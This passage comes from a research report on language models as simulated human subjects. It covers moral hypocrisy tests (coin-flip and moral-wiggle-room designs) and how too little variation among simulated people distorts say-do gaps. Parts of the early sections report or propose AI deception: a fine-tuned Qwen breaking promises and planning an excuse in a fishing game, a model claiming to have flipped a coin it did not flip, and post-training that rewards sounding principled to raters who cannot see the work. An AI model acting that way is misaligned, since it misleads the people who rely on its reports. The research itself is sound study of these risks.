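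Another pilot study did find a gap between words and acts. Each model could transfer up to 30 imaginary cents to a Person X. GPT-4o gave 14 cents to a Person X who said the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who said the two were equally likely, although it had rated the first statement poorly in a separate study. Claude, which had judged more harshly than GPT-4o, gave nothing to the first and 15 cents to the second, consistent with its judgments.

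None of these experiments had a model rate its own answer, though self-ratings were half of Valdesolo and DeSteno's measurement. Researchers could show a model one of its own earlier answers, labeled as its own in half the conversations and as a stranger's in the other half. If the model rated the answer higher when it was labeled as its own, it would be judging itself more leniently than a stranger.

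### Choosing not to know

People can also appear moral by avoiding information. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, one player chose between two options that paid both that player and someone else.

| | Chooser gets | Other player gets, if interests conflict | Other player gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

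When people knew that interests conflicted, about three quarters gave up a dollar and chose B. In another version, they didn't know whether interests conflicted but could find out for free by clicking a button. A little under half didn't click, and where interests did conflict, well under half of people chose B. Economists call this use of ignorance moral wiggle room. One explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, and not looking lets them take the $6 without feeling selfish.

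In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Tony Hua (2026) of the University of California, Merced, plans to test this explanation with a language model. Hua reasons that a model has no identity, emotions or moral self-image to protect, so if wiggle room depends on protecting a self-image, a model playing the same game shouldn't show it. Hua plans to vary the instructions, for example by telling the model to maximize its payoff, to follow fairness norms, or to expect outside observers to judge its decision. None of the instructions mentions whether to look at the hidden payoffs.

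Hua would count a model's behavior as wiggle room only if it showed two differences of at least 10 percentage points each. The model would have to look at the hidden payoffs less often when another player is affected than when all the money goes to the model, and choose selfishly more often when the payoffs start out hidden than when it sees them from the start. Requiring both is sensible, since a model told to maximize its payoff might skip looking because the information can't earn it anything. That model would choose selfishly whether or not the payoffs were hidden, and so fail the second condition.

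The sample in Hua's February 2026 plan is small for the conclusions it is meant to support. Each combination of instruction and condition gets 40 runs, and if no difference reaches 10 points, Hua will stop there and conclude that wiggle room doesn't emerge at a meaningful level. But if the true rates are near 50%, two groups of 40 can differ by 20 points by chance, so the real difference could be sizable even if the observed one is under 10 points. The plan is also inconsistent about how the human volunteers will judge the decisions. Hua predicts in one place that they will blame a selfish choice less if the chooser never looked, and in another that they will blame it more.

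Hua's premise rules out a motive in the model but does not account for imitation. A model trained on many stories about people who preferred not to know might choose not to look because the people in those stories don't look. If the model shows wiggle room, that would be evidence that models can copy the behavior without the motive, as the inheritance view predicts, but it would not refute the theory that people avoid information to protect their self-image. The model might also recognize the game, as models seem to recognize other famous experiments. Hua also plans to ask the model how often people in an earlier study looked, so its predictions of people could be compared with its own choices.

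In March, Hua added a group of people who play the same game as the model, with 120 people for each of three sets of payoffs. This would provide the matching human data that most studies of models lack. When Hua last updated the public registry in April 2026, the study was still in development and due to end on December 31. A search found no published results.

### Flipping a coin for a model

Moral hypocrisy requires something to gain or lose, and telling a model that it has $6 may not provide that. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) does show that payoffs in a prompt can affect behavior. It tested models in social dilemmas where ethical norms conflict with the most profitable strategy. No model behaved morally throughout, and their behavior changed with the game, the moral framing, the opponent's moves and threats to their survival. But a model that openly takes the money is only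 selfish, and to be hypocritical it must also claim or feign fairness.

Researchers could adapt Batson's design using the tedious tasks that Wang and colleagues offered their models in short and long versions, such as converting 40 or 80 numbers to Roman numerals. A model could assign one version to itself and the other to a second agent. It would have a coin-flipping tool and a note that most agents consider a coin flip the fairest way to decide. It would then do its share of the work and tell the other agent how it had decided.

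This test could reveal more than Batson's original. His participants flipped a coin in private, so he could infer cheating only from how improbably often the group won. A coin-flipping tool keeps a record, so researchers could see each time a model lost the flip and took the short task anyway, or claimed to have flipped when it hadn't. They would also need a control in which the model divides the work between two other agents. A bias toward options in a particular position would appear there too, even though the model has nothing to gain.

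### What text alone could teach

A model could learn conflicting judgments from text alone, because it can draw on two kinds of writing without having a motive. It could also learn both halves of a double standard. People write much more about other people's prejudice than about their own, so a model trained on their writing could be quick to condemn a statement by a Person X. It could learn leniency from memoirs and forum posts, which are full of people explaining why their own case was different, but it would apply that leniency to anyone speaking in the first person. If a model judged its own past answers more leniently than identical answers from a user who writes "I", copying wouldn't be enough to explain the difference.

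Language models can also learn the outward form of moral pretense from text. Kumar and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen on documents about exploitative people, and in the fishing game it broke its promises and once planned an excuse. The model learned the pattern from the documents, but it had a reason to pretend only because the game let it gain by emptying the lake and misleading its partners.

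Post-training could give a model an incentive to be hypocritical, even without hypocrites in its training text, if it rewards the model both for finishing tasks and for sounding principled to raters who can't see its work. Batson's participants had a similar incentive, with raffle tickets instead of training reward.

The coin test could help separate imitation from the model's own preferences if researchers changed what the model stands to gain. They could run it once with the Roman numeral task and once with a story in which a character assigns himself raffle tickets. If the model cheated only in the story, that would point to imitation of people like Batson's participants. If it played the character honestly but cheated to avoid converting 40 more numbers, it would be acting on a preference of its own, regardless of where it had learned to hide that preference.

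## How too little variation among simulated people distorts the gap

Most human say-do gaps, like the cheating in Batson's coin-flip experiment, are facts about groups. Some people say yes and then do nothing, some say no and then act, and many do as they say. Researchers who use simulated subjects instead will measure the gap correctly only if those subjects vary as much as real people do. Simulated subjects usually vary less, a problem known as flattened variance.

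### The people who make up a gap

Psychologists call people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers", and people who act without having intended to "disinclined actors". *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* surveys health workers about flu vaccination and counts both groups, and *From Intention to Enactment* does the same for students and regular exercise.

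| | Flu vaccine, 547 health workers | Exercise, 1,670 students |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to and do | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Intend to and don't (inclined abstainers) | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| Don't intend to but do (disinclined actors) | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Don't intend to and don't | 36.6% | 24.7% |
| Gap between intending and doing | 11.9 points | 15.5 points |

The gap equals the share of people who intended to act but didn't, minus the share who acted without intending to. Because the two groups offset each other, the gap hides much of the inconsistency: 23% of the health workers fell into one group or the other. Both surveys are imperfect tests, because the health workers stated their intentions after the flu season in which their vaccinations were counted, and the students reported their own exercise.

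A simulated population can get the totals wrong, or get them right with the wrong mix of people. A gap of 12 points could come from 12% inclined abstainers (people who intend to act but don't) and no disinclined actors (people who act without intending to), or from 30% and 18%. A clinic would need to know which mix it had when deciding how many reminders to send.

### Simulated people who are too typical

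In *Out of One, Many*, an encouraging early study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on real participants in a large American election survey, with details such as race, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each person had voted. Its average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, and 40.4% of the real respondents reported voting for him. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. When Argyle and colleagues assigned each simulated voter the more likely candidate, 85% to 89% of the votes matched those of the real person.

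Votes are easy to simulate because a backstory that includes the person's party nearly determines the answer. The simulated vote matched the reported one for 97% of strong partisans, but for only 53% to 62% of independents with no leaning, which is not much better than chance. The survey recorded what people said about their votes, so the comparison was between two sets of statements.

The results differ for attitudes that a profile doesn't determine. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had two models answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 people from a survey of 28 European countries.

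| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the profile explains (total human variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance that the profile explains (own total variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Independent patterns across the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with the typical human answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The simulated people's answers were closer to the typical answer for their profile than the real people's were. But they correlated only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the answers of the specific people they simulated. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that the total variance was roughly 89% of the human variance for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5-mini. So a researcher who checked only the overall spread might find Gemini's close to the human spread, although most of it came from differences between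 profiles and little from differences between people with the same profile.

Other audits find a simpler lack of variation. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered one survey question as each of 30 real people. The standard deviation among the real people was 0.83 points. It was smaller among the simulated people for 29 of the models, and averaged 0.55. Similarly, most simulated participants in the experiment by Aher and colleagues gave the exact melting point of aluminum. But *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer, produced too much variation among respondents.

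### Right effects with the wrong spread

A simulation can pass one test and fail another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management. In one, a manager orders stock before knowing the demand. People order too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones, and nearly all the models did the same. The best models reproduced most of the nine findings.

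Zhang and colleagues then compared the full distributions of human and model answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to shift to match another. All the models' answers were far from people's. In the stock experiment, people's orders covered a wide range, while even the strongest models' orders took only a few values. For Llama 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments.

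Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, applied the same kind of check to groups of interacting agents, running 12 open models through five games with published human results. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds, but ten of the models cooperated in at least 73% and the other two in at most 7%. Six of the 12 made the same choice in nearly every round of all 30 runs.

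In another game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a shared pot. People give about half at the start and about 15% ten rounds later. Eight of the 11 models with complete data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start.

A lack of variety may be part of the reason the models' giving doesn't decline as people's does. Many people give as long as others do and cut back when someone doesn't, so a few selfish players can pull down the whole group. Four copies of one model that all start by giving half have no selfish player to react to. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in the first round and half in the last. The game itself doesn't prevent the decline, since giving fell from 48% to 7% when the players were simple programs that imitate people's conditional giving. Bin Tareaf used models small enough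 to run on a single consumer graphics card, and leading models may behave differently.

### What flattening does to a gap

A simulated population can have the right average on a seven-point scale and still vary too little. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. If the variance is too small, the share must be too close to 0% or 100%. Say-do gaps often compare two such shares, so too little variation changes the gap.

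Suppose that a model exaggerates majorities by turning every probability p into

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

This cubes the odds, so odds of 7 to 3 become 343 to 27. Sampling does the same thing to a choice between two options when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, is one third. Apply the formula to two invented human gaps of the same size:

| | Say they would | Do it | Gap |
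|---|---|---|---|
| People, first act | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Simulated people, first act | 93% | 23% | 70 |
| People, second act | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Simulated people, second act | about 100% | 77% | about 23 |

The same distortion more than doubles one gap and shrinks the other. The formula stretches differences in probability within the range of about 30% to 70%, by up to three times near 50%, and shrinks differences outside it. Both gaps exactly triple in log-odds. At least 30% of the real people must be inclined abstainers for each act, but the minimum among the simulated people is 70% for the first act and about 23% for the second.

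If the model always gave the most likely answer, the first gap would be 100 points and the second zero. An extreme gap in a simulation may therefore be a poor measure of inconsistency. In the attack game from an earlier comparison, simulated players almost always attacked the target they thought best defended, possibly because the model exaggerated a modest tendency.

The cubing formula never changes which of two probabilities is larger, so a simulation distorted in this way would still show that people do less than they say, or that one treatment works better than another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found effects in the right direction but of the wrong size, although the cause may differ. Three models played 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines. People rated headlines that suited their own side as more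 accurate than headlines that suited the other side. This difference was 86% as large in GPT-5.2's ratings, 36% as large in those of Google's Gemma, and absent in those of a small Llama model. Showing an AI's verdict on each headline explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 16.8% of the variation in Llama's.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) advises that when simulated people have the right average but too little variance, researchers can rely on the qualitative patterns and should be careful with the quantities. For say-do gaps even the direction can fail, because a population may contain groups whose gaps run opposite ways. In this invented example, two groups of equal size each go through the cubing formula:

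| | Say they would | Do it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, group 1 | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| People, group 2 | 45% | 55% | −10 |
| People, both groups | 71.5% | 67.5% | 4 |
| Simulated people, both groups | 68% | 82% | −14 |

Group 1 does less than it says it will, and group 2, like LaPiere's hoteliers, behaves better than it says it will. Flattening nearly erases group 1's gap and almost triples group 2's, so the population as a whole appears to behave better than it says it will. Researchers could check for this distortion by reporting each group's gap separately.

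### When deeds follow words too closely

Flattening can also hide inclined abstainers without changing the totals much. A real person's words and acts depend on background, but also on mood, money, memory and recent events. If a simulated person's words and acts depend almost entirely on the same short profile, the words will match the acts too often.

If one score computed from the profile determines both what people say and what they do, apart from unrelated noise in each, the correlation between saying and doing equals the share of variance that the profile explains. With the figures from Suchecki and Florès, the correlation would be 0.19 for people and 0.70 for Gemini. This is only an illustration, because their questions covered attitudes, and real people's words and deeds are connected in other ways.

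Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that language models systematically overstate the link between believing misinformation and being willing to share it. People in three surveys rated false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them. Belief and willingness to share correlated at .61 for claims about public health, .42 for climate change and .34 for politics. The models overstated the link even though they received the same people's profiles and answered the two questions in separate prompts. They also relied heavily on people's attitudes and largely ignored whom those people talked to. The study measured stated willingness to share, not actual sharing, so it doesn't show that the models overstate the link between intention and conduct.

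Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, expect language models to inherit human say-do gaps, and expect simulated people to behave, at best, as if everyone did what they said. They add that people often fail to act because they don't know an option exists or can't manage the paperwork, and that models trained to be helpful are poor at imitating this. Several of these researchers work for Artificial Societies, a simulation company, though their argument is a warning to its customers.

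### Remedies

The most common remedy is a richer backstory. Suchecki and Florès describe 19 studies, published in 2026, that built "digital twins" from detailed data about real individuals. The twins still varied less than people did, and their answers correlated only about 0.2 with those of the people they copied. More detail improved the relative differences between twins but didn't recover individual answers. A longer profile gives the model more to base a typical answer on, but it still leaves out whatever makes people with the same profile differ.

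*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 findings about privacy and computer security. Backstories written for the specific scenario substantially improved the models' scores on tests of behavior, but their effect on attitudes varied from model to model. If a backstory changes simulated behavior but not stated attitudes, it also changes the gap between them, which could become more or less realistic.

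The behavior scores, which exceeded 95 out of 100 in some set-ups, depend on how many times more common an act is in one condition than in the other. They don't compare this ratio with the human one. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on a casual website and 50% on a formal one, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is about 54. A score above 95 requires a ratio of more than 60. Exaggerated effects therefore score higher, and too little variation among simulated people can produce such effects.

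Changing how a model samples its answers takes fewer resources. In the cubing example, tripling the temperature would restore the human probabilities exactly. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the temperature and related settings often brought the spread of answers closer to people's, and sometimes let an open model match or beat a more expensive one. But the right setting depends on how much the model exaggerates, which researchers can learn only from human data. The setting that corrects the model's statements also may not correct its choices. Nor does extra randomness restore the missing differences between individuals. When Suchecki and Florès ran the same profiles repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that profiles leave unexplained.

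Asking models to reason first mainly shifts their average response. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people order more stock when they pay for it themselves than when customers pay in advance. Reasoning raised the model's average order from 9.2 to 10.0 units in the first case and from 7.9 to 9.5 in the second. Both averages moved closer to people's, but the difference between them fell from 1.3 units to 0.5. Separately correcting what simulated people say and what they do can shrink the gap between the two in the same way.

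Training on human answers is the remedy with the best direct evidence, though that evidence is thin. Such training improved the simulations in both the poll study by Suh and colleagues and the attack game, but the poll predictions still fell well short of what a second sample of real people would give. Zhang and colleagues note that this training usually takes tens of thousands of data points, which laboratory experiments rarely supply. To simulate say-do gaps, the data would also have to include what people do. According to Kutzner and colleagues, researchers have so far checked simulated people against actual behavior only in laboratory tasks and economic games.

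Base models are a plausible remedy because reward training narrows a model's answers. GPT-3, which produced the early successes, had no assistant training, and base models predict both polls and moves in repeated games better than aligned models do. Zhang and colleagues credit instruction training for their models' success at reproducing effects, but they tested no base models. Base models can instead vary too much, because they sometimes answer at random, and this noise shrinks a gap. Noise and flattening could cancel out and give the right gap by accident.

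The remaining option is to correct the simulation with a small sample of real people. Kutzner and colleagues cite work in which simulated estimates for a population were off by 24% to 86% before such a correction and by less than 5% after it. The correction adjusts the totals but leaves each simulated person's answers unchanged, so it doesn't identify the inclined abstainers. Identifying them would require a sample that records both what each person said and what they then did.
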